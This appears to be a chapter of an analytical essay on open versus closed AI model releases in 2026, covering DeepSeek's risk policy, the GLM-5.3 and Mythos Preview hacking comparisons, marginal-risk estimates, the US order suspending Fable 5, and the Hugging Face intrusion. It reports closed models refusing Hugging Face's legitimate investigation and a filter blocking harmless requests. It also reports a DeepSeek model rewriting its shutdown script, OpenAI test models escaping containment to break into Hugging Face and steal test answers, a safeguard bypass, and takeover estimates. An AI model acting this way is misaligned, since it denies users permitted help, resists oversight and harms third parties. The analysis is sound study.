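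ChinaTalk noted that the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, never came up in the four-hour investor meeting. Investor meetings are not usually about safety, so this is weak evidence about how carefully DeepSeek works. But Liang told the investors that reaching AGI was the company's main purpose. When he argued for openness, both in 2024 and in the leaked minutes, he talked about researchers, customers and the growth of the industry, and hardly considered whom a published model might hurt.

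### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models.

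| Result in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Usual safety checks |
| At least as strong as that model, but behind leading closed models | Further risk analysis, protective measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| Level with leading closed models or ahead of them | Documented evidence that the risk is well below the company's "red lines" |

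Testers must also examine the model without the hosted service's filters, because the filters can greatly change how it behaves. The research organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but under this policy it could offer its best model only as a hosted service, which Liang seemed to rule out in 2024. DeepSeek now accepts that evidence of danger can override its culture of sharing. The fixed red lines also partly address Wallace and colleagues' warning against relying on marginal risk alone.

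### Commercial reasons to open and to close

Companies can make money from either kind of release, and the reasons at Meta and DeepSeek are common ones.

| Choice | Commercial reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Catch up, by getting outsiders to adopt and improve the model | Developers built many variants of Llama after 2023 |
| Open | Recruit researchers who want others to use their work | Liang said that openness attracts people to DeepSeek |
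| Open | Sell hosting | Businesses pay DeepSeek to run models they could download |
| Open | Sell chips | DeepSeek published code that makes Huawei's AI chips more useful |
| Open | Weaken rivals | Llama put companies that sell access under financial pressure, according to TIME |
| Closed | Charge for access | Anthropic sells access to Claude through an app and an API |
| Closed | Protect methods | OpenAI cited competition as one reason for not describing GPT-4's design |

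The chip example shows how a company can benefit from openness that promotes another company's product. DeepSeek cannot freely buy the best American chips, so it needs good Chinese ones. In December 2026 it published code for running models efficiently on Huawei's Ascend chips. Other Chinese companies can now learn from that code, and Huawei's chips become more attractive to buyers. An expert interviewed in 崔's *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (2026) said that DeepSeek had not yet published everything needed for a complete online service, such as the software that balances work between machines. A competitor would still have to build those parts. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* reports that one of DeepSeek's engineers gave a more idealistic reason for opening the underlying software in October, which was to help AGI arrive sooner.

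A company's interests can change with its market position. In 2024, Liang's interviewer named OpenAI and the French company Mistral as developers that had moved from open to closed models. In October 2026, Mistral announced its latest large model, Mistral Large 4, before releasing any weights.

A fixed philosophy of openness cannot explain why Meta published some Muse models and not others. A conditional philosophy, such as "publish unless the model is too dangerous", could explain it, but then the decision also depends on evidence about danger. DeepSeek has consistently published its main models, which fits a belief in openness better. But openness has so far been good for DeepSeek's business, so nobody has seen what Liang would do if it became very expensive.

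### Why a company chose and what the choice does to others

"It is our culture to share" explains why a company published its model, but not whether the model will hurt people. Those who claim that release is only a matter of the developer's preference treat the company's reason for publishing as if it also settled the question of harm.

Moral philosophers have long distinguished whether an act is right from why someone does it. Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that someone who saves a drowning person does what is right, whether from duty or in the hope of payment. He thought the motive affects only how we should judge the rescuer. Immanuel Kant cared far more about motives, but he still thought that a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only to keep customers does what duty requires, though he gave the shopkeeper no moral credit for it. Some philosophers think a bad intention can make an act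 wrong. That would matter if a developer published a model to help criminals, but neither Meta nor DeepSeek has that aim.

A company's motive for publishing a model does not change the harm or benefit that results from people using it. Suppose two companies publish identical models, one because it believes in sharing knowledge and the other to ruin a competitor. A swindler can do the same damage with either model, and a hospital that runs either one on its own computers keeps its patients' records equally private.

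One benefit of open release is lower prices. Björkegren cites two studies that found that open-weight models cost customers 70–90% less than closed models of similar ability. Customers get those savings even if Meta published Llama partly to put pressure on its rivals. Closed release can also do good when the motive is selfish, because a company that keeps its model private to charge for it can still close a hacker's account.

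Zuckerberg suggested that closed developers warn about open models because they sell access to their own models. They do have that interest, but their warnings could still be correct, just as Zuckerberg's claims about safety could be correct even though Meta benefits when people believe them. The way to find out whether a model will help attackers is to test it.

Björkegren looked for signs of what investors expect from open and closed AI. He studied 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, of which 23 were open and 24 closed, and measured how the yields on US government bonds moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. A bond's yield is the annual return that a buyer gets at its current price. Because many of these periods overlapped, he estimated the effects of both kinds of release together. His equation amounts to

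Δy(t) = μ + Σ αₛ·Oₛ(t) + Σ βₛ·Cₛ(t) + ε(t).

Here Δy(t) is the change in the yield on day t, μ is its average daily trend, and ε(t) is whatever the releases do not explain. Oₛ(t) is the number of open releases made s days before day t, with s running from −15 to 15, and Cₛ(t) is the same count for closed releases. The sum of the αₛ is the total movement around an open release, and the sum of the βₛ is the total movement around a closed one.

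Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13–0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11–0.15 points around open ones. If there were no real difference between the two kinds of release, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time. The rise around open releases is less certain on its own. Open models tend to be weaker than the best closed ones, and many are Chinese, but Björkegren found that neither fact consistently explained the pattern.

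This suggests that investors treat open and closed releases as economically different, but it does not show who they expect to gain. Yields could rise because open models lead more companies to borrow for their own AI systems, or because investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe. Other news could also have moved yields if companies tend to release open and closed models at different times. Share prices would be better evidence of who investors expect to gain or lose. In 2023 and 2024, the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones, which might mean investors expected open models to take profits from big technology companies. But many of these results were too uncertain to rely on, and over the whole period Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases.

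### Where motives still matter

Outsiders often have to take a developer's word about safety, and how much they should trust that word depends partly on the developer's interests. DeepSeek decides for itself whether a model is far enough below its red lines. According to ChinaTechNews, its risk management policy relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and the company has not promised to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management, product and operations teams as well as from safety and law. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubted whether companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. This doubt is a good reason to want someone else to repeat DeepSeek's tests, though it does not show that they are wrong.

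A developer's motives also help people predict whether its next model will be open. A business that builds its products on an open model can keep the version it has, but it will eventually want a better one. If the developer publishes weights because it does not sell access, it may stop when it starts selling access. Meta's customers therefore have reason to watch how much Meta comes to depend on its API. A company's stated philosophy is more credible when following it means giving up profit. The blogger at kuber.studio proposed a similar test for DeepSeek, which is to see whether, once it has a model that customers cannot easily replace, it still prices its service to recover the cost of chips in ten months.

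Companies can also gain by calling a model more open than it is. In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI*, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse (2024) examined more than 45 AI systems on 14 aspects of openness, including the training data, the documentation and the licence. They found that many systems whose developers called them "open source" were open-weight at best. These developers get credit for openness while avoiding scrutiny of the data they used. They may also hope for lighter regulation, since the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties.

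Motive helps distinguish an honest mistake from deception here, but the false label misleads people either way. A researcher who picks a model labeled open source to study how its training data affected it will find the data missing. Even a defender of the prerogative version should object, because a developer's right to keep its data private does not include a right to claim it has shared them. Zuckerberg called Llama open source in 2024, which it was not. In October 2026, Meta more accurately described Muse Spark Open as an open-weight model.

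## Two models with similar hacking ability, one withheld and one released

In 2026 Anthropic and the Chinese company Z.ai each built a model that could break into software with little human help. Anthropic let only selected defenders use its model, Claude Mythos Preview. Less than five months later, Z.ai published the weights of its model, GLM-5.3. The two models were so close in ability that ability alone can't explain the companies' opposite decisions.

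### Anthropic's head start for defenders

Hackers break into software with exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw to do something the owner does not want, such as reading private files. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that the company announced the model on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release.

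*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), explains why the company limited access to its model. Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain the same hacking ability, which would make serious attacks much easier. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before then, so it gave trusted security teams access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Those teams found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

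Anthropic gave no access to its ordinary customers or to defenders it had not selected. A security team outside the project could benefit only when a supplier inside it fixed a program the team used. The figure of 10,000 also overstates how much safer people became, because a flaw remains dangerous until the software's maker writes a fix and users install it. Chmura expected attacks on known but unfixed flaws to increase over the following months.

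### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai considered the model so capable that the company postponed publishing the weights for about two weeks to run more tests and strengthen the safeguards.

During the delay, only selected partners and verified users could use the model's most sensitive functions, according to KrASIA, a business news site. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the universities and companies that tested the model with Z.ai, including Tsinghua University and the security company Qi An Xin. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The model has 320 billion parameters, too many to run on most home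 computers.

Z.ai also argued that releasing the model would help defenders. It wrote that a world with "open attack surfaces" needs "an open shield". It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the core of Linux, and it offered to scan the code of open-source projects. It acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

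These discoveries are good evidence that the model can help defenders, but weak evidence for publishing its weights, because Z.ai and its partners made them while the weights were still private, just as the members of Project Glasswing used a closed model. A developer can also run a scanning service without publishing the weights. The case for open weights depends on defenders who cannot use a hosted model, or whom its developer turns away. Hugging Face, for example, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading American models refused to help.

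Both companies also had commercial interests. Anthropic charges for access to its models. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, and by late June they had risen more than 2,000% as GLM-5.2 attracted attention. But each company defended its decision by predicting that its way of releasing a model would leave people safer, not by citing a preference, and at least one of these predictions could be wrong.

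### How close the two models were

Fasano and colleagues published their comparison of the two models on 29 September. Their main test, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the tester gives the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the later fix. The model then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, describes ExploitBench in detail.

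In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%). If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time. Repeated attempts at the same flaw are probably not independent, so the small difference is even weaker evidence that Mythos Preview is better.

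ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit a flaw that somebody else has found. Anthropic's other tests covered more of the process:

- **An internal benchmark.** On 100 randomly chosen tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 never did.
- **A day with a human expert.** GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into an exploit that could read a visitor's files. The expert spent less than an hour supervising it. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

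The day with the expert shows how much work the model can save a skilled person, but not what a beginner could do with it. GLM-5.3's safeguards also proved weak.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it benefits if customers and lawmakers come to see open models as dangerous. But it has little to gain from telling customers that a free model nearly matches one of its own. Other testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. In September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model so far at hacking, and placed it about four months behind the best American models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

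The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. The model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, which Irregular had also seen closed models do. Remembering the original code can make a planted flaw easier to find, so such tests may exaggerate the model's ability to find flaws in unfamiliar software.

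CAISI's ExploitBench percentages are much higher than Anthropic's because CAISI gives credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash. CAISI also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table shows these results alongside Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Public from June 2026 | 21% | CAISI |
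| Kimi K3 | Due at the end of July 2026 | 32% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Public about two weeks after 14 August 2026 | 54% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Private | 57% | CAISI |

CAISI and Z.ai may have set up the test differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, GLM-5.3 scored much closer to Mythos Preview than to the best earlier open-weight models. Its release therefore gave the public considerably more hacking ability than was freely available a month earlier.

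### The months between closed and open models

Before GLM-5.3 appeared, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long open models usually take to catch up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with closed models released earlier. If an open model performs about as well as a closed model released five months before it, the gap is five months.

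AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for technically minded novices to ones for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also let the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

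AISI concluded that the leading open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The network attack is the weaker evidence, since AISI had few such networks to test on and none had active defenders. AISI may also have underestimated the open models, because it did little to get the best performance out of them. It warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the sudden improvement Mythos Preview had brought. GLM-5.3 came close within five months.

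The gap gives defenders who can use the best closed models a few months to fix flaws before everyone has a similar model without the same safeguards. If AISI's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic could delay but not prevent the spread of Mythos Preview's abilities. How much its decision helped depends mostly on what defenders did during the delay.

Open models can also save defenders money. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at its developer's prices, and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project might be able to afford only GLM-5.2. Criminals benefit equally from the lower price. According to Blanco, Anthropic estimated that using GLM-5.3 to produce one exploit for a publicly known flaw cost $20.40.

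### How to estimate marginal risk

To judge how much harm GLM-5.3 added, an analyst needs to know what would have happened if Z.ai had kept the weights private. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a six-step procedure. They found that earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, was not enough to establish how much risk open models added beyond that of existing technology. The table applies their steps to GLM-5.3.

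| Step | Answer for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Criminals use the model to turn a flaw into an attack before users install the fix |
| Estimate the risk without the release | Criminals already have older open models, closed models they can misuse, and ordinary hacking tools |
| List the existing defences | Software updates, searches for flaws, and monitoring of company networks |
| Look for evidence of added risk | The model scores well above earlier open-weight models, but nobody has a reliable count of attacks that used it |
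| Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk | Developers can search their own code with the same model, but many users install updates late |
| State what is uncertain | How well the tests predict real attacks, and when an equally capable open model would have appeared anyway |

An invented example shows how these answers fit together. Suppose that criminals carry out 10 successful attacks a month if a developer publishes its model, and 7 a month if it does not. Suppose also that somebody else will publish an equally capable model after 5 months. The release then adds

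(10 − 7) × 5 = 15 attacks,

before subtracting those that defenders prevent with the model. There would be 50 attacks in those five months, but 35 of them would have happened anyway. If defenders used the published model to prevent 6 attacks, the release would add 9. If they prevented 20, the release would leave the world with 5 fewer attacks than before.

Only attacks that defenders could not have prevented without the published weights should be subtracted from the harm of open release. If a company would have found the same flaw with a closed model, finding it does not count as a benefit of open release.

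The result depends heavily on how soon an equal model would appear. If the wait is 2 months instead of 5, the release adds 6 attacks instead of 15. Lambert (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* that Moonshot AI promised to publish the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 4 November, about ten weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, Z.ai made that ability available about ten weeks sooner. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's high general benchmark scores do not establish that it was as good at hacking, and Moonshot might have waited longer if Z.ai had not published first.

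A count of attacks also doesn't measure how severe they are. One attack that closes a hospital can do more harm than fifteen that deface websites. An analyst would have to estimate the damage from each kind of attack, which is harder than counting attacks.

### Whether attacks followed the release

Nathan Lambert, who covers open models in his newsletter *Interconnects*, thinks people exaggerated the danger. In April he called warnings about an open version of Mythos Preview "fearmongering". In early October he argued that the release of GLM-5.3 had tested those warnings. Z.ai had published the model's weights more than a month earlier, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview in April, the world would probably have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no disaster.

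By then nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, which is fairly good evidence against the most alarming predictions. If the release had caused widespread failures of banks or power grids within weeks, people would have noticed even without knowing which model was responsible.

It is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on a private computer leaves no record with Z.ai, and victims seldom learn what software the attacker used. Suppose the release added three attacks in its first month, as in the invented example, and investigators could identify the model behind one attack in 20. The investigators would still have an 86% chance of tying none of the three to GLM-5.3.

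The same problem affects Lambert's point, reported by Blanco, that most known attacks with AI involved closed models. The companies that run closed models can search their records for attackers and publish what they find. Nobody has comparable records for open models, so closed models would make up most of the known cases even if attackers used both equally.

Lambert's claim about April also doesn't follow from what happened in September. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the members of Project Glasswing had already used Mythos Preview for months to search for flaws. If Anthropic had released the weights in April, attackers would have had the model before most of that work was done. September may therefore have been calm because Anthropic was cautious.

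Lambert returned to the subject at the end of October, after developers had disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October". The flaws affected widely used software such as GitLab, and news reports described emergency security teams as strained. The disclosures do not show that attackers were using GLM-5.3, because defenders and other models also find flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming, since companies would have to change how they work with software, at considerable expense.

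Researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios mentioned this in its report on GLM-5.3, but the attack happened before Z.ai published the weights, so the release could not have caused it.

Epoch AI, a research group, has since used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in the Firefox browser and build an exploit. The exploit could have let an attacker steal private files from a Firefox user who visited a prepared website. Lambert pointed out that an attacker would still have to build the site and attract victims to it. The experiment suggests that people outside the large AI companies can now find serious flaws with an open model. Whether that makes users safer depends on who finds the flaws first and how quickly the software's maker responds.

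Joshua Saxe, who used to lead technical work on AI security at Meta, is more worried about models like GLM-5.2 than about Mythos Preview. He argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most criminal groups do not depend on a single difficult task, but a model they can run privately could help them with many tasks at once. He also discussed with ChinaTalk why AI has so far favoured defenders, who have used it to fix many bugs. These views are compatible, because defenders may benefit sooner than criminals.

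### The excuse that someone else would have released it

Developers of open models often say somebody else would have published a similar model anyway. In marginal-risk analysis, this prediction helps measure how much harm the release adds. People also use it to deny responsibility for the harm, but that requires a separate argument.

A prediction that an equal model will appear anyway should say when, because the release can cause harm until then. In the invented example, an equal model appears after five months, and the release causes 15 extra attacks in the meantime. The victims might have been attacked later anyway, but that doesn't excuse the harm, just as a murderer isn't excused because the victim would eventually have died of something else.

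The excuse is more plausible if a rival would have published an equal model on the same day, because the release would then add no attacks. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), and thought that a person who judges acts only by their consequences must sometimes accept it. He contrasted this outlook with a principle he found in the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's work, that one should not let evil into the world through oneself, even if it will come another way. Someone who holds this principle can reject the excuse immediately, but must also refuse when refusing helps nobody or when a less careful person will do the job instead.

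Glover answered a similar excuse with his best-known example. A hundred bandits come to a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has harmed someone. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the whole village still goes hungry, but each bandit can say that he made no difference to anybody, because no villager can notice the loss of one bean. Glover argued that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm even though nobody could perceive that share.

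This is a good reply to a developer that says its contribution was too small to matter, but it is less effective against one that says its contribution was unnecessary. Each bean a bandit steals adds to the hunger, whereas a second open model with the same abilities may add no harm beyond the first. Blaming both developers requires a further reason, such as Lepora and Goodin's view of complicity, on which unnecessary help can still count as help.

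Glover also pointed out indirect effects. One person's refusal can encourage others to refuse, and one person's participation can make it seem normal. These effects matter a great deal for AI developers because they watch each other closely. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and each publishes because it expects the other two to do so. Each prediction is correct, but only because all three companies use it as an excuse to publish. If one company publicly held back and asked the others to join it, they might hold back too. The attempt might also fail, since one company going ahead is enough to make the capability available. A developer that sincerely believes it is replaceable should therefore at least find out whether its rivals would agree to wait.

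A developer that relies on the excuse gives up much of the claim that release is only a matter of preference, because it appeals to the effects of the release rather than to its own preference. Kilcher did the same when he defended GPT-4chan.

Critics of closed release sometimes argue that withholding a model is pointless because a similar one will soon be public. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published a version of this argument that called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to concentrate on securing their computer systems. That advice is sensible whatever companies decide about release. But securing those systems takes time, and withholding a model provides some, so even a five-month delay can be worth having.

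### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

Software companies can send a fix for a flaw to millions of computers, but there is no comparably quick way to protect people from a new disease. A model that helps amateurs make biological weapons could therefore do far more harm than one that helps with hacking. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much harm such a model could do, soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 could help amateurs in this way.

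Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates marginal risk by comparing two scenarios. In one, developers publish the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs. In the other, only closed models with good safeguards have this ability. Greenblatt thought publication would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, though he was very uncertain.

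Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought that open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year.

To reach 100,000 deaths a year, the increase must be about 0.33 percentage points, or some of the pandemics must be worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt noted that the estimate depends heavily on how many moderately competent people want to cause a pandemic, which nobody knows well. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would be a yearly loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubted that open weights had ordinary economic benefits that large.

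Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. He worried most about future AI systems escaping human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, averaged across possible futures. Open weights could reduce this danger by letting safety researchers outside the big companies retrain a model and study its internal workings. Open weights could also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

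This argument works because the later danger is so large. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so reducing the danger by one part in 16,000 would offset 100,000 deaths. No experiment could detect such a small effect, and publication could easily increase the danger instead. Greenblatt acknowledged that open models might also help researchers make AI more powerful, which he thought was probably harmful. If the net effect were to increase the danger by one part in 16,000, publication would cause about 200,000 expected deaths instead of breaking even.

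Readers of the post raised other doubts. One wrote that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller models. If so, developers could publish small models for research and keep the most dangerous ones private, with little loss to safety. Another worried that a state such as North Korea, which probably could not build a leading model itself, might adapt a published one.

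Based on his estimate, Greenblatt would not campaign for publishing such models, because the deaths are a large harm and the benefits are uncertain. But he thought that people who worry mainly about losing control of AI should not campaign against it either. He would change his mind about models that could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help, since publishing those would probably worsen the larger danger of losing control. In the meantime, he wanted developers of open models to remove virology from the training data and to support stricter checks on companies that sell made-to-order DNA.

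Greenblatt thought publication would probably be beneficial overall, but he did not think a company was entitled to make the decision alone. He called publication "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, made the decision. His estimate implies that a company would expose people around the world to a risk of death for a benefit it could not prove, so the choice is far from private.

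Greenblatt also wrote that the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their models. A company that opposes open release for safety reasons can therefore weaken the best argument for it by giving those researchers better access.

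## When users of closed models lost access in 2026

People can use a closed model only as long as its developer is willing and able to serve them. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two newest models, and all their users lost access the same day. A month later, staff at Hugging Face tried to use closed models to investigate a break-in, but the models refused to help. Both events hurt people who had no say in whether the developers published the models' weights.

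### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted defenders in Project Glasswing, which had begun with Mythos Preview.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. This included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check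 nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models remained available.

The government did not publish the order. The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power to restrict sales of computer chips to China, but never so broadly.

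The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including several older and weaker ones, could write the same code. If the tests were sound, this is a good argument that the bypass added little marginal risk. But Anthropic had a strong interest in the result, and the government kept its evidence secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the order was reasonable. Just Security noted speculation that officials were singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk in February.

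The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

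Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The weaker Opus 4.8 answered those requests instead. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some subscribers complained when they learned that they would soon have to buy usage credits for Fable 5. Anthropic did not connect the new price to the order.

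### What users did without the models

Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). European governments, companies and research institutes in Project Glasswing lost access without notice. When the British government asked for an exemption, the White House replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026).

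The harm was probably modest. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few people could have come to rely on it, and its users could still use Opus 4.8. Suspending a model that hospitals had used for years would be much more serious.

Some American companies turned to Chinese open-weight models, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* describes a surge in June. But the order was only one possible cause. Chinese models could cost as little as a twentieth of what Anthropic charged for Mythos, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase switched much of its work to them because of rising fees. Z.ai also began releasing GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The four most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were already Chinese in the week of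 the order (Fortune, 2026).

Governments responded more directly to the order. Three days later, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal and proposed ways for Europe to depend less on foreign services.

The order also shows an advantage of closed release. Anthropic removed a model from every user within hours of receiving the letter. If the Amazon researchers had found a serious danger, removing it would have protected many third parties, and nobody could have done the same with published weights. A developer can use this control to stop a criminal, but a government can also use it to cut off a hospital, so it matters who can use it and for what reasons.

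### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July, Hugging Face found that AI agents had broken into part of its network over a weekend. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered the public models it hosts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how staff investigated the break-in.

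Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and first tried to analyse it with leading closed models through commercial APIs. The log contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. It helped them finish in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. Hugging Face later said that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that had refused much of the work (Fortune, 2026).

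Hugging Face did not yet know who had attacked it. It thought the agents ran on either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without any. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

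OpenAI said its security team had also noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion when the two companies made contact. OpenAI shut down the prototype and tightened its controls on testing, which slowed its research somewhat. It also found that the models had got into four accounts on other companies' services during the incident. Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in the test, and only OpenAI had access to the prototype. A model can therefore harm people who don't use it, even when its developer keeps it private.

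The two companies drew somewhat different lessons from the incident. OpenAI emphasised better containment and admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which offers approved defenders more help with security work. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the incident proved that no "single company working in secret" could solve AI safety. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

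Hugging Face's written advice was more moderate. The company recommended that, before an attack happens, defenders choose a capable model they can run themselves. It added that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. This seems right, because a filter that let anyone paste in attack commands and ask what they do would also help attackers.

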